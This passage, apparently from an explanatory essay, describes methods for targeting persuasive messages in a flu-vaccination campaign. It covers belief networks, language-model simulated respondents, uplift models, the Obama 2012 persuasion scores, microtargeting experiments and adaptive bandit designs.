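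The network can reveal relationships that a simple correlation hides. Powell and colleagues had hoped to persuade parents by correcting the idea that a baby's immune system has a limited capacity, but this belief had almost no correlation with the intention to vaccinate. In the network, people who held it were more likely to think that vaccines strain the immune system, which discourages vaccination, but also more likely to think that childhood diseases are severe, which encourages it. These opposing links may explain the weak correlation. If both are causal, correcting the belief might not make parents any more likely to vaccinate.

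An organisation can use such a network to choose its message. Suppose a health authority's flu network links the intention to get vaccinated to two beliefs: that the vaccine works, with a weight of 0.5, and that flu is dangerous, with a weight of 0.2. One leaflet would raise the first belief by 0.1, and another would raise the second by 0.4. The expected gains in intention are 0.05 and 0.08, so the authority should print the leaflet about danger, even though that belief has the smaller weight. The calculation would be the same if the leaflet greatly exaggerated how many people die of flu. A company selling a useless flu remedy could also use this method, with different beliefs in the network.

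All this depends on the network's arrows pointing the right way, which a one-time survey can't establish. Someone whose child reacted badly to a vaccine may come to distrust doctors in general, but the researchers ruled out influence in that direction. Their rule made little difference to how well the models fitted. They took this to mean that their theory did not conflict with the data, but it also means the data gave little reason to prefer the theory. People may also decide against a vaccine first and find reasons later, which the network can't represent either.

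Weisman and Gibson (2025), in *Modeling a network of beliefs surrounding parents' endorsement of COVID vaccines*, repeated the exercise with 1,524 American parents and got similar accuracy. The direction of six of the 32 arrows was decided by chance. In their simulations, the most promising messages were about how well COVID vaccines work and how they benefit the community, whereas in earlier work on measles they were about the danger of the vaccine and the severity of the disease. The authority would therefore need a new survey for flu. Weisman and Gibson report that Powell's team used the method in a 2023 follow-up to design a message that improved attitudes to vaccines, which gives it some experimental support.

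A network is also much less accurate when its inputs are guesses. If browsing data predict Maria's distrust of medicine with a correlation of 0.4, and that distrust has a correlation of 0.5 with believing the vaccine is dangerous, then her browsing predicts that belief through distrust with a correlation of only 0.2 (0.4 × 0.5).

### Simulated respondents

A language model could also answer the survey in people's place. The authority would describe an adult to the model, such as a 34-year-old woman who rents a flat and has two children, and ask how she would answer a question about flu vaccines. It would repeat this for thousands of descriptions that match the census and add up the answers. For more detail, the authority could give the model a long interview with a real person and ask it to answer as that person would. Both methods would let the authority try a thousand scripts overnight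 without phoning anyone.

Language models might be able to simulate the opinions of different groups, because they have learned from text by enormous numbers of people and so may have picked up how opinions vary with age, place and circumstances. But in the experiment by Zaman and Garimella, the model relied on stereotypes to infer people's characteristics from their messages. If a model uses the same stereotypes to simulate people from their characteristics, its simulated pensioners will be more like the popular idea of a pensioner than real ones are.

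Simulated answers can also be too uniform. If 60% of women with a given profile would accept a vaccine, a model that always gives the most likely answer will predict yes for all of them. Asking for a probability instead might fix this, but the probability could still be wrong. If simulated answers overstate acceptance by 8 percentage points, generating ten million of them won't reduce that error, whereas a random sample of 1,000 real people has a margin of error of about 3 points.

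A model's agreement with old polls is weak evidence of accuracy, because its training data may include the results. A fairer test uses new questions and compares more than the averages, since a model can get the overall percentage right while being wrong about who holds which view. Models also lack information about news that came out after their training, so a model trained in June would have no data on a rumour about that year's vaccine that spread in October.

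The authority could use a small real survey to correct the simulation. Suppose the simulated answers for the whole population are 64% in favour. For 500 randomly chosen adults who also took a real survey, the simulated answers are 66% in favour and the real answers 58%. The simulation is 8 points too high for them, so the corrected estimate for the population is 56%. This removes the average bias, but it saves money only if the simulated answers follow the real ones closely from person to person. Otherwise the authority would do about as well using only the 500 real answers.

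### Predicting who will respond

The inferences described so far are about what people are like or what they think, not whether a call would change what they do. A model could predict almost perfectly what the 800,000 firmly decided adults will do, but calling them would not change it.

Kosinski and colleagues suggested an early form of personality-matched advertising, in which insurance adverts might stress security to anxious people. But their data came from questionnaires and profiles, and included neither adverts nor reactions to them. We cannot tell just from knowing that someone is anxious whether a frightening phone call would persuade them to visit a clinic or make them hang up.

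Technology Networks' *Will Vaccine Skeptics Change Their Minds?* describes a model that estimates how much discomfort people feel from holding conflicting beliefs, and uses this to predict who will change their opinion after seeing evidence. Even an accurate forecast of this kind can mislead an authority running a campaign, because some of those people would have changed their minds anyway. To predict uplift, the change caused by the campaign itself, the authority would need results from a randomised experiment.

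## Predicting whose mind or behaviour a message would change

Suppose the authority runs that experiment. It phones a random sample of adults, leaves another random sample alone, and checks both groups' vaccination records in the spring. The invented results below are messier than the earlier ones, because some calls help only a little and some backfire.

| Group | Adults | Vaccinated without a call | Vaccinated after a call | Effect | Gain from 100,000 calls |
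|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 300,000 | 90% | 90% | 0 points | 0 |
| B | 200,000 | 50% | 56% | 6 points | 6,000 |
| C | 400,000 | 20% | 22% | 2 points | 2,000 |
| D | 100,000 | 30% | 27% | −3 points | −3,000 |

If the authority makes its 100,000 calls at random, it reaches 30,000 people in A, 20,000 in B, 40,000 in C and 10,000 in D, and gains 0 + 1,200 + 800 − 300 = 1,700 vaccinations. Calling only group B gains 6,000. Calling only group C, the people least likely to get vaccinated, gains 2,000, and calling only group A, the people most likely to, gains none. A model that predicted vaccination perfectly would give the four groups scores of 90, 50, 20 and 30, but the authority could not tell from those scores that B is the group to call.

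### What an experiment can and cannot reveal

No experiment can show whether a call changed what Maria did, but one can measure the average effect among people who resemble her. Uplift has the formula

τ(x) = E[Y(1) − Y(0) | X = x]

where X stands for a person's features, x for particular values of them, and E for the average. So τ(x) is the average difference that a call makes among people with features x. For group B it is 0.06.

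Künzel, Sekhon and colleagues (2017), in *Meta-learners for Estimating Heterogeneous Treatment Effects using Machine Learning*, point out that different individual effects can produce the same data. If vaccination in group B rises from 50% to 56%, the calls may have persuaded 6% of people and put nobody off, or persuaded 20% and put off 14%. The group's average effect is still the best available guess for each member, as measured by average squared error, but it can hide a good deal of harm.

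It is easy to overlook this when setting up the prediction problem. In *Machine learning and behavioral economics for personalized choice architecture*, Hrnjic and Tomczak (2019) propose training a model on past nudges, each labelled 1 if it "worked" for a person and 0 if it didn't. Nobody can collect that label, because it depends on what the person would have done without the nudge. If the authority used the nearest substitute and counted every vaccination after a call as a success, the calls would seem to have worked for 90% of group A and only 56% of group B. Hrnjic and Tomczak do include "no nudge" among the model's options, and they warn that a wrongly chosen nudge may be worse than none, as with group D.

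### Three ways to estimate uplift

The simplest method fits two models, one to the people the authority called and one to the people it didn't. Each model predicts the chance of vaccination from a person's features. The authority then runs both on Maria's features and subtracts the second prediction from the first. If the predictions are 57% and 51%, her predicted uplift is 6 percentage points. Künzel and colleagues call this the *T-learner*, with T for "two".

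Each model is built to predict vaccination well, and their errors don't cancel when the authority subtracts one prediction from the other. Künzel and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment that has many untreated people and very few treated ones. In a flu version, the authority has called 500 people and has not called another 50,000. Without a call, 30% of people under 65 and 70% of people aged 65 or over get vaccinated. A call adds 5 percentage points at every age.

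The uncalled model is trained on 50,000 people and captures the jump at age 65. The called model is trained on only 500, so the analysts sensibly restrict it to a straight line, which gives about 53% at age 60 and 58% at age 66. Subtracting the uncalled model's predictions from these gives an estimated uplift of 23 points for 60-year-olds and −12 points for 66-year-olds. The authority would therefore phone the 60-year-olds and avoid the 66-year-olds, although calls work equally well on both.

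Künzel and colleagues designed the *X-learner* for this situation. In the flu example it works like this:

1. Fit the same two models as before.
2. For each called person, subtract the uncalled model's prediction from what the person actually did. A 60-year-old who got vaccinated scores 1 − 0.30 = 0.70, and one who didn't scores 0 − 0.30 = −0.30.
3. For each uncalled person, subtract what the person did from the called model's prediction.
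4. Fit a new model to each set of scores, to predict the scores from people's features.
5. Average the two new models, giving more weight to the one that relies on better information.

At age 60, 35% of called people get vaccinated, so their average score is 0.35 × 0.70 − 0.65 × 0.30 = 0.05. At age 66, the average is 0.75 × 0.30 − 0.25 × 0.70, which is also 0.05. The jump at 65 has disappeared, so even a very simple model can find the true effect of 5 points. The scores from step 3 are poor because they rely on the straight line, but they hardly matter because they are usually weighted by the share of people who got a call, here about 1%.

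Künzel and colleagues tried their methods on two persuasion experiments, one with letters about voting and one with doorstep conversations about prejudice, and found that effects varied between people in both. Ravven (2015) reports in *Refining persuasion experiments, from vaccines to voting* that Jasjeet Sekhon, one of the X-learner's inventors, was also working with public health officials to increase vaccine acceptance.

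*Estimation and Inference of Heterogeneous Treatment Effects using Random Forests* (Wager and Athey, 2015) introduced the *causal forest*, which is built to find differences in uplift directly. It consists of many decision trees, each of which splits people by one feature after another, such as whether they are over 50 and then whether they have moved recently. The splits are chosen to separate people with large effects from people with small ones. Each branch ends in a small group. If 54% of the people in Maria's group who were called got vaccinated, and 47% of those who weren't called did, that tree's estimate for her is 7 percentage points. The forest averages the trees' estimates.

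A tree that searches through hundreds of possible splits will find some where the people who were called did unusually well by luck. Wager and Athey therefore make the trees "honest" by using one random part of the data to choose the splits and a different part to estimate the effects, so that luck in choosing a split doesn't inflate the estimates. They proved that with enough data, and under certain conditions, the forest's estimates centre on the true effect with a margin of error that analysts can calculate. According to *Estimating Treatment Effects with Causal Forests* (2019), the software package grf first uses ordinary forests to predict each person's outcome and chance of treatment, and then uses those predictions to grow the causal forest.

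Economists also use these methods where nobody ran an experiment. *United in Currency, Divided in Growth* (2026) applies causal forests to countries that adopted the euro, and warns that the method assumes the recorded features account for every relevant difference between the treated and the untreated. A health authority should be wary of that assumption. If staff last year called whoever had a working number on file, the people they called would be those who keep in touch with their doctors, and who would probably have had more flu jabs even without a call.

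None of these methods is always best. The X-learner beat the alternatives in *Credit Access is Associated with Improved Food Security* (2026), a study of the Horn of Africa, but in Künzel and colleagues' simulations the best method depended on the data. The authority therefore has to find out which one works best on its own data.

### Testing the predictions with an uplift curve

The authority could test its survey model against answers it had withheld. As Wager and Athey note, no such test is possible here, because nobody knows the true effect for even one person. The authority can test the ranking instead:

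1. Before fitting any model, set aside some of the people in the experiment, both called and uncalled.
2. Predict the uplift of everyone set aside, and rank them from highest to lowest.
3. Among the top 10%, compare the vaccination rates of called and uncalled people. The difference estimates the average effect in that slice.
4. Multiply the difference by the number of people the slice represents in the whole population.
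5. Repeat for the top 20%, 30% and so on, and plot the results.

The plot is an *uplift curve*. It shows how many extra vaccinations the authority would gain by calling any given share of the population in the model's order. For the four groups, the curves would pass through these points:

| Share of adults called | Ranked by true uplift | Called at random | Ranked by chance of vaccination |
|---|---|---|---|
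| 10% | 6,000 | 1,700 | 0 |
| 20% | 12,000 | 3,400 | 0 |
| 50% | 18,000 | 8,500 | 12,000 |
| 60% | 20,000 | 10,200 | 9,000 |
| 90% | 20,000 | 15,300 | 15,000 |
| 100% | 17,000 | 17,000 | 17,000 |

The best curve rises steeply through B, less steeply through C, stays flat through A and falls at the end, where the calls reach D. All the curves meet at 100%, because order doesn't matter if everyone gets a call. Ranking people by their chance of vaccination gains nothing from the first 30% of calls, which all go to A. It beats calling at random only when between about 42% and 57% of people have been called, after the calls have reached B. This could happen even with a model that predicts vaccination extremely accurately.

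A real curve would be much less smooth. If the authority set aside 10,000 called people and 10,000 uncalled ones, group D would contain about 1,000 of each. Its measured effect of −3 points would have a margin of error of about 4 points, so the authority could not be sure that its calls were doing harm there. It also has to avoid trying 20 models on the same people and keeping the one with the best curve, since some of that model's advantage would be luck.

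### The Obama campaign's persuasion scores

Barack Obama's 2012 campaign is the best-documented attempt to predict which real voters a message would influence. Nickerson and Rogers (2014), in *Political Campaigns and Big Data*, describe three scores that campaigns calculate for each person. A behaviour score is the chance that someone will vote or donate, and a support score is the chance that they prefer the candidate. A responsiveness score predicts how they will react to being contacted, so it is a form of uplift.

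As Nickerson and Rogers explain, a support score of 50 means only that the campaign can't guess a person's views. Half the people with that score may be firm supporters and the other half firm opponents, so the score alone is a poor reason to send them persuasive messages. Vaccination rates have the same weakness. A group in which half the people always get a flu jab and half never do would look just like group B until the authority tried calling it.

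David Nickerson, who was the campaign's director of experiments, gives a full account of its main test in *Persuasion and Persistence* (Nickerson, 2025). The campaign drew a sample of 750,000 registered voters with working landlines in 19 states. It matched them in pairs on 13 traits, such as age, party and voting history, and randomly chose one member of each pair to be called. Between 23 January and 24 February 2012, volunteers tried 345,481 numbers and completed 54,649 calls. They asked people which candidate they supported and used the persuasive part of the script only with those who weren't certain. A few days later, a survey company that knew nothing about the experiment phoned both members of some of the pairs and got 18,554 responses.

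Among respondents who chose between Obama and Mitt Romney, 48.1% of the group assigned to calls chose Obama, compared with 46.0% of the other group. Volunteers had spoken to only 38% of the respondents they were supposed to call. If an unanswered call has no effect, the whole difference comes from that 38%, and the effect on people who took the call was 5.3 points, with a margin of error of about 4. That is large for a single phone call about a sitting president. But volunteers got through to only 16% of all the people they tried to call. If the effect was the same for everyone they reached, the average effect was less than 1 point per number dialled.

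It is unclear how long the effect lasted. An automated survey six to ten weeks after the calls put it at 5.0 points, and another at 12 to 16 weeks put it at −1.2. Nickerson concludes that about 80% of the effect survived to the first survey and none to the second. But the surveys had only about 2,600 and 3,400 respondents, and each estimate has a margin of error of more than 8 points. The effect could therefore have vanished by the first survey or still been present at the second.

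The campaign then modelled which kinds of voters had responded most and gave voters a persuasion score. Nickerson writes that this score became the "backbone" of its targeting on television, online and in the field. Big Think calls the work uplift modelling and says the scores directed the volunteers' "every move".

The experiment is fairly good evidence that the calls worked, but there is less public evidence that the scores correctly predicted whom they would work on. The check Nickerson describes found that people with higher scores were more likely to tell pollsters they were undecided. That is encouraging, but undecided people are not necessarily open to a volunteer's call, and an uplift curve would have been a much better test. The experiment was also too small to provide much evidence about the scores' accuracy. If the analysts had divided the respondents into five equal groups, the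 margin of error for each group's effect would have been about 9 points, nearly twice the average effect.

Nickerson and Rogers estimate what such scores could be worth with a hypothetical campaign in Florida, where 8.5 million people vote. They assume that contact moves the average voter by 2 points, which they consider high. The assumed effect is 6 points in the most responsive fifth of voters, 4 in the next fifth, 2 in the middle fifth and 0 in the fourth, while the last fifth moves 2 points the wrong way. A campaign that can afford to contact a fifth of the voters gains 102,000 votes with the scores and 34,000 without them. A rich campaign that tries to contact everyone it wants to, but reaches only half of them, gains 102,000 with the scores and 85,000 without. The difference of 17,000 is 0.2% of all the votes, but 23% of Obama's 2012 winning margin in Florida.

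The scores therefore matter most to campaigns that can contact few people. Nickerson and Rogers point out that they don't help if the message persuades nobody. The estimated benefit of targeting also depends on the assumption that some voters are three times as responsive as the average.

### How much people differ

A large test of political adverts suggests that this assumption is too generous. Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020), in *The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context*, ran 59 experiments with 49 adverts and 34,000 people during the 2016 US presidential election. In each of 29 weeks, they recruited a new sample of Americans, showed some of them one or two recent campaign adverts and the rest a car insurance advert, then asked them all about the candidates. Because every experiment used the same design, differences in method could not explain why results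 varied.

On average, an advert moved the rating of the candidate it targeted by 0.05 on a five-point scale and vote choice by 0.7 percentage points, though the effect on vote choice was too small to distinguish from zero. Democrats, Republicans and independents responded by similar amounts, as did people in battleground states and elsewhere. Attack adverts worked about as well as positive ones. The clearest exception was that Democrats, but not Republicans, responded more to adverts supporting their own party than to adverts supporting the other.

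Coppock and colleagues estimate that the true effects on vote choice had a standard deviation of about 2 points, so most lay within 4 points of the average. That standard deviation is small in absolute terms but almost three times the average effect. It did not grow when they also separated people by party and type of state, which suggests that most of the variation was between adverts rather than between people. The standard deviation for candidates' ratings did grow, from 0.07 to 0.15 on the five-point scale, so people may differ more in how an advert changes their opinion of a candidate than in how it changes their vote.

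These experiments could easily have missed differences in how people respond. Coppock and colleagues did not measure personality or interest in politics, and they tested one or two extra adverts in a campaign that was already showing people hundreds of thousands. Most people also have firm views on presidential candidates, which makes their minds unusually hard to change. Flu jabs may be different, because a reminder could work well on people who mean to get one but forget, and do nothing for anyone else.

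The authority can work out how much this matters. Suppose that uplift follows a bell curve across the population, with an average of 1.7 points and a standard deviation of s, and that the model's predictions have a correlation of r with people's true uplift. If the authority calls the 10% of adults with the highest predictions, then

average effect per call = 1.7 + 1.75 × r × s points.

The 1.75 is how far the top tenth of a bell curve lies above the average, in standard deviations. For 100,000 calls, this gives:

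| Standard deviation of uplift | Extra vaccinations, perfect ranking (r = 1) | Extra vaccinations, weak ranking (r = 0.4) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 1,700 | 1,700 |
| 0.5 points | 2,600 | 2,100 |
| 1 point | 3,500 | 2,400 |
| 2 points | 5,200 | 3,100 |

If people hardly differ in how they respond to a call, targeting gains little even with a perfect model. With a standard deviation of 0.5 points and a weak model, it gains about 400 vaccinations, and the authority might do better to spend the experiment's budget on more calls. Small differences also make mistakes less harmful. With a standard deviation of 0.5 points, a call would make almost nobody less likely to get vaccinated, but with 2 points it would have that effect on about a fifth of the population.

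### Choosing among several messages

So far the authority has had one script. With several, it could call the same people but choose the script that should work best on each. This helps only if different people respond best to different scripts. Suppose a reminder raises vaccination by 6 points among younger adults and 2 among older ones, while a script about safety raises it by 3 and 1. Younger adults respond more to both scripts, but everyone should get the reminder because it works better in both age groups. If the safety script raised vaccination by 4 points among older adults, and the two groups were the same size, matching scripts to age would gain an average of 5 points, compared with 4 for giving everyone the reminder.

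Tappin, Wittenberg and colleagues measured this kind of gain in *Quantifying the potential persuasive returns to political microtargeting* (2023). The MIT News article *Study: Microtargeting works, just not the way people think* describes the method. More than 23,000 people first saw either basic information or one of many video adverts about a policy, which was either an immigration bill or universal basic income. The researchers trained a model on the results and tested it on more than 5,000 new people, who each saw the advert that had done best overall, a random advert, or the one the model had chosen for them.

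Choosing adverts by a single characteristic, such as party, was up to 70% more effective than showing everybody the best advert. If the best advert moved opinion by 2 points, targeted adverts would move it by up to 3.4. Targeting by more characteristics, up to four, added nothing further. The gain differed a lot between the two policies, and was smaller in a second experiment that simulated a less common kind of campaign. David Rand, one of the researchers, told MIT News that it was "clearly not mind control". The results suggest that a campaign doesn't need a detailed profile of each person, since a voter list that records party would have done as well.

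*Does Microtargeting Work?* (Jacobs-Harukawa, 2021) found a larger effect in a much smaller experiment, held six days before the 2020 election with five real adverts against Joe Biden. A model trained on earlier participants, who had seen a random advert, chose adverts for later ones. Among 586 people who supported neither party and had not yet voted, the chosen adverts reduced the share intending to vote for Biden by 7.1 points more than random ones did. The experiment detected no effect among Democrats, among Republicans or in the sample as a whole.

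This is weaker evidence than Tappin and colleagues' experiment. People were assigned to groups by order of arrival rather than at random, although the switch took less than an hour and the groups looked alike. The effect on voting was also no longer statistically significant under a different method of analysis. Still, the effect appeared among the people one would expect to be most persuadable, and Coppock and colleagues' experiments were not designed to match adverts to people in this way.

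Newer results mostly favour sending everyone the same message. In *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, messages from a language model moved attitudes by 2.5 to 4 points, but customised messages did no detectably better than a generic one. Climate messaging research described by LSE (2025) concluded that campaigns can shift attitudes with broad appeals to the majority, without showing different people different parts of the message.

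The health authority does have one advantage over all these campaigns, because it could use vaccination records to see what nearly everyone in its experiment did, including people who don't answer phone surveys. Rand points out that a company selling goods online learns who bought them and can keep improving its targeting, while a political campaign gets very little reliable information on how people's attitudes and votes change. Obama's analysts had to survey people by phone, and about nine in ten didn't respond.

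## Choosing what to test next with active learning

The health authority needs to call many people to measure a small effect, even when vaccination records show who got a jab. If half of all adults get vaccinated without a call, and the authority calls n people and leaves another n alone, the standard error of the difference in vaccination rates is √(0.5/n). An n of 5,000 gives a standard error of 1 percentage point. The margin of error is then about ±2 points, and halving it would take four times as many people.

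Measuring the average effect of one script therefore takes 10,000 people, which the authority can manage. But suppose it wants to know which of four scripts works best in each of 100 groups, such as women in their thirties who rent. Each group then needs 5,000 people for every script and another 5,000 who get no call. That comes to 100 × 5 × 5,000, or 2.5 million people, in a population of 1 million. The authority would have to call 2 million of them, 20 times as many as its budget allows.

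Models such as causal forests reduce these numbers by using results from similar groups, but the authority still can't test everything. Active learning is a set of methods for choosing which questions the authority should use its calls to answer.

### Paying only for useful data

The simplest method is *uncertainty sampling*, which collects data on the people whose predicted probability is closest to 50%. If a model gives Maria a 52% chance of believing that the vaccine causes flu, and her neighbour a 3% chance, the authority would survey Maria. But the model may already have plenty of data showing that people like Maria split evenly, and surveying more of them would then be a waste. One remedy is to fit the model several times on different samples of the data and survey the people whose predicted probabilities differ between the versions.

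Reducing uncertainty isn't always useful, because the answer may not change the decision. The *expected value of information* is how much better a decision would turn out, on average, if the data were available first. Suppose the authority knows that script A raises vaccination by 3 percentage points, while a new script B is equally likely to raise it by 1 point or by 4. B's average is 2.5 points, so without a test the authority would use A for all 100,000 calls and gain 3,000 vaccinations. With a perfect test of B, the authority would use whichever script was better and gain 3,500 on average. A test is therefore worth up to 500 vaccinations. If B's possible effects were 1 and 2.9 points, a test would be worth nothing, because the authority would use A whatever the result.

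Saar-Tsechansky and Provost (2004), in *Active Learning for Decision-Making*, turned this idea into a rule for choosing data. Their example was a charity that spent 68 cents on each letter and received an average of $15 from the people who replied, so a letter pays for itself if the chance of a reply is above about 4.5%. Learning that someone's chance is 30% rather than 20% makes the model more accurate but doesn't change the decision, since the charity would write to that person anyway. Their method, GOAL, therefore favours people whose estimated chance is close to the break-even point. It picks them partly at random, so that it doesn't spend the budget on a few odd cases.

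A test of GOAL used the records of a real campaign, revealing each person's reply only when a method selected that person. All the methods began with the same 2,000 replies. Another method, designed to make the probabilities as accurate as possible, needed more than 2,000 further replies to raise the share of correct mailing decisions from 15.1% to 16.4%. GOAL needed about 300 for the same improvement, even though its probabilities were less accurate on average.

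The improvement was much smaller in absolute terms. Under both methods, nearly everyone was still sent a letter, including almost nine in ten of the people who weren't worth writing to. With the main model, the two methods' profits differed by less than 3%. GOAL's lead in correct decisions also shrank from nearly 10% after 400 purchases to about 2% after 3,000, which suggests that choosing data carefully helps most when there is very little of it.

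The authority could use the same rule for uplift, although it would have to collect data on whole groups of called and uncalled people. Suppose it can afford to call every group with an uplift above 4 points. Groups estimated at 9 or 0 points, each with a margin of 2, need no more testing. A group estimated at 4 points with a margin of 3 does need more, because its true uplift could be above or below the cutoff.

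An *adaptive questionnaire* applies this reasoning to a single conversation by using each answer to choose the next question. Suppose a caller has time to ask Maria one question. The model estimates a 50% chance that she believes the vaccine causes flu and a 95% chance that she knows where the nearest clinic is. Uncertainty sampling would pick the question about flu. But the question about the clinic is more useful if the caller has no good reply to that belief and can give directions in ten seconds.

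In *Adaptive Randomization in Conjoint Survey Experiments*, Gosciak, Molitor and Lundberg (2026) use earlier responses to adapt a survey in which people choose between two profiles, such as two immigrants seeking admission to a country. The aim is to learn how much the effect of one attribute, such as education, varies with others, such as age and country of origin. A health authority could do the same with features of a clinic appointment, since evening opening may matter much more to people with jobs than to pensioners.

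### Shifting people towards the better message

An ordinary experiment splits people equally between messages until it ends, even if one message is obviously failing. A *bandit algorithm* changes the split as results come in. The name comes from "one-armed bandit", a term for a slot machine. A gambler facing several machines has the same problem, because each pull on an unfamiliar machine provides information but may pay out less than a familiar one would have.

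*Thompson sampling*, which dates from 1933, gives each message a share of the next batch equal to the probability that it is the best one. Offer-Westort, Coppock and Green (2021), in *Adaptive Experimental Design*, describe the standard version for outcomes that either happen or don't:

1. Start by treating every success rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely for each message.
2. After a batch, replace this with a curve of plausible rates. For a message with s successes and f failures, it is the Beta(s + 1, f + 1) distribution, which peaks at the observed rate and gets narrower as data accumulate.
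3. Draw a random rate from every message's curve, note which message has the highest, and repeat this thousands of times.
4. Divide the next batch according to how often each message came out highest, then go back to step 2.

Suppose 30 of the 500 people who hear message A book an appointment, and 40 of the 500 who hear message B do. The curves are Beta(31, 471) and Beta(41, 461). A draw from B's curve beats a draw from A's about 89% of the time, so B gets about 890 of the next 1,000 calls. The difference is not yet significant by conventional standards, because chance would produce a gap this large about one time in five even if the messages worked equally well. Thompson sampling favours B on this weak evidence but still gives A some calls in case A is better. If 62 of the 890 people who hear B then book, and 10 of the 110 who hear A, B's share of the next batch falls to about 70%.

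Offer-Westort and colleagues simulated experiments with nine messages and ten batches of 100 people, and counted how often each design identified the best message:

| True success rates | Thompson sampling | Equal split |
|---|---|---|
| One message at 20%, eight at 10% | 96.8% | 90.9% |
| One at 20%, one at 18%, seven at 10% | 71.5% | 63.5% |
| One at 11%, eight at 10% | 19.3% | 18.0% |

The last row probably resembles most persuasion, where messages' success rates differ by about a percentage point. Guessing would identify the best message 11% of the time, so neither design yielded much information from its 1,000 people. Thompson sampling also estimated the best message's success rate less precisely than the equal split did.

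They then tried Thompson sampling on 1,000 Americans recruited online, who said how they would vote on differently worded ballot measures. For "right-to-work" laws, which stop employers from requiring union membership, a wording that opened with a promise to protect "life, liberty, or property" quickly took the lead. By the end, it had been shown to 721 respondents and had a 91% probability of being the best of the eight wordings. The ten wordings of a minimum-wage measure produced no clear winner, and the leading one had only a 22% probability of being the best. In simulations based on those results, Thompson sampling picked the best minimum-wage wording 47% of the time, compared with 36.5% for an equal split, according to *Errata for Adaptive Experimental Design*.

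An ordinary bandit measures uplift poorly because people who get no message usually do worst, so the algorithm stops assigning anyone to that group. Offer-Westort and colleagues designed a version that keeps the control group about as large as the leading message's group. They used it to compare five ways of getting Americans to answer factual questions about the economy more accurately. The best was a lottery in which each correct answer gave an extra chance to win a $100 gift card. Among Republicans, it raised accuracy by 4.1 points, with a standard error of 1.7. Splitting participants equally among the groups would have given a standard error of about 2.5, too large to distinguish the effect from zero.

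### Helping people now or learning for later

A bandit can get good results during an experiment but take a long time to identify the best message. Once Thompson sampling favours B, it makes few calls with A, so it is slow to rule A out. Qin and Russo (2024), in *Optimizing Adaptive Experiments*, study a small change called top-two Thompson sampling. The algorithm draws a leader as usual, then keeps drawing until a different message comes up as a challenger. It uses the leader with some fixed probability, such as 70%, and the challenger the rest of the time. In their simulations, this made experiments much shorter with almost no loss in overall results.

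That would suit a flu campaign, which must finish before flu season ends. But Qin and Russo's theory assumes a very large population and messages whose effects differ enough to detect. They warn against applying it when the differences are tiny, in which case it may be better to pick a decent script and start calling.

If the authority only wants to measure an effect precisely, it should assign more people to the group whose outcomes vary more. *Optimal Adaptive Experimental Design for Estimating Treatment Effect* (Li, Simchi-Levi and Zhao, 2024) gives the example of a new drug whose results have a variance of 81, compared with 1 for the old drug. The standard deviations are 9 and 1, so nine-tenths of the patients should get the new drug. *Adaptive Experimental Design for Policy Learning* (Kato, Okumura and colleagues, 2025) extends this approach to finding the best option for each type of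 person. Unequal allocation would do little for the flu campaign, because vaccination rates of 50% and 56% have standard deviations of 0.500 and 0.496, which makes an equal split almost perfect already.

### Matching charities to people

A *contextual bandit* uses people's characteristics as well as past results. Suppose the 1,000 calls in the example above went equally to younger and older adults. Among the younger adults, 10 of 250 booked after message A and 30 of 250 after B. Among the older adults, 20 of 250 booked after A and 10 of 250 after B. An ordinary bandit would still give everyone an 89% chance of hearing B, while a contextual one would give B to nearly all the younger adults and A to about 97% of the older ones. With many characteristics, the groups become too small to tally separately, so the algorithm fits a model instead.

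*Contextual Bandits in a Survey Experiment on Charitable Giving* (Athey, Byambadalai and colleagues, 2022) is one of the few tests of this method on real people. Participants answered questions about themselves and their politics, then saw one of eight charities or campaign groups, including Greenpeace, Planned Parenthood, Black Lives Matter and the National Rifle Association. They rated from −10 to 10 how "people like you" would feel about a $1,000 donation to that organisation.

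The algorithm learned from ten batches of about 150 people. Before each batch after the first, it fitted 50 decision trees, each to a different random resample of the results so far. If 30 of the 50 trees recommended Greenpeace for someone with a given set of answers, that person had roughly a 60% chance of seeing Greenpeace. The researchers also gave every charity a minimum probability of being shown, which fell slowly, so that early bad luck couldn't eliminate it. They then tested the final targeting rule on new participants.

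The rule scored 5.65, compared with 4.69 for showing everybody Greenpeace, the best single choice. The whole gain came from the 437 people the rule assigned to the NRA, who rated it 4.3 points higher than Greenpeace. The 461 people assigned to Black Lives Matter would have rated Greenpeace about as highly, and the 125 assigned to Planned Parenthood would have rated Greenpeace 2.1 points higher.

Targeting by political leaning achieved little. Showing liberals Planned Parenthood instead of Greenpeace raised their average rating by 7.2%, and showing conservatives the NRA raised theirs by 2.6%. Both gains were smaller than their standard errors, so they could easily be due to chance. The conservatives included independents, which may have reduced the difference. Views on abortion were much more informative. Among people who wanted it banned or tightly restricted, the NRA scored 71% higher than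 Greenpeace. A campaign might therefore gain less from buying everyone's party affiliation than from asking a single well-chosen question.

The researchers also chose the charities to make targeting worthwhile. In a pilot that included the Salvation Army, which liberals and conservatives both liked, no targeting rule did detectably better than showing it to everyone. They therefore left it out of the main experiment. A health authority would have no reason to leave out a script that everybody likes, so it should expect a smaller gain from targeting.

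Adapting the experiment mainly benefited its participants. In simulations based on the data, it reduced their average shortfall from the best possible rating by about 20% compared with an equal split, but improved the final targeting rule by only about 1%. In the simulations based on the pilot, ordinary Thompson sampling produced slightly worse rules than an equal split, apparently because it stopped testing some charities too early.

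Kasy and Sautmann are more optimistic. In *Adaptive experiments for policy research*, they argue that a design like theirs finds the best policy faster and with fewer observations than a standard experiment. Athey and colleagues included Kasy and Sautmann's algorithm in their simulations, where it did no better than an equal split. But Kasy and Sautmann's task was to find one policy for everyone, which is easier than finding the right charity for each kind of person because a small sample can mislead in fewer ways.

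### What campaigns gain from testing adverts

Political campaigns already test their messages on a large scale, but they usually keep the results private. Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues (2024), in *How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters*, obtained every relevant test that one company, Swayable, ran for Democratic and other left-leaning campaigns in the 2018 and 2020 American elections. The archive has 146 experiments on 617 video adverts, with more than 500,000 respondents. Because it is complete, it includes the disappointing results that might otherwise have been left out. Respondents saw either a campaign advert or an unrelated public service announcement, then said how they would vote.

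| Elections | Average effect on vote choice | Standard deviation of adverts' true effects | People per advert |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018, Congress and other lower offices | 2.3 points | 1.4 points | 479 |
| 2020, Congress and other lower offices | 1.2 points | 0.5 points | 348 |
| 2020, president | 0.8 points | 0.3 points | 717 |

The adverts' effects differed by very little in absolute terms, but their standard deviation was about half the average effect, so it was common for one advert to be 50% more effective than another. The researchers had assistants record features of each advert, such as its tone, messenger and emotion, but found almost no consistent link between these features and the advert's effect. What worked in 2018 often didn't work in 2020, which suggests that a campaign has to test its own adverts rather than rely on general advice.

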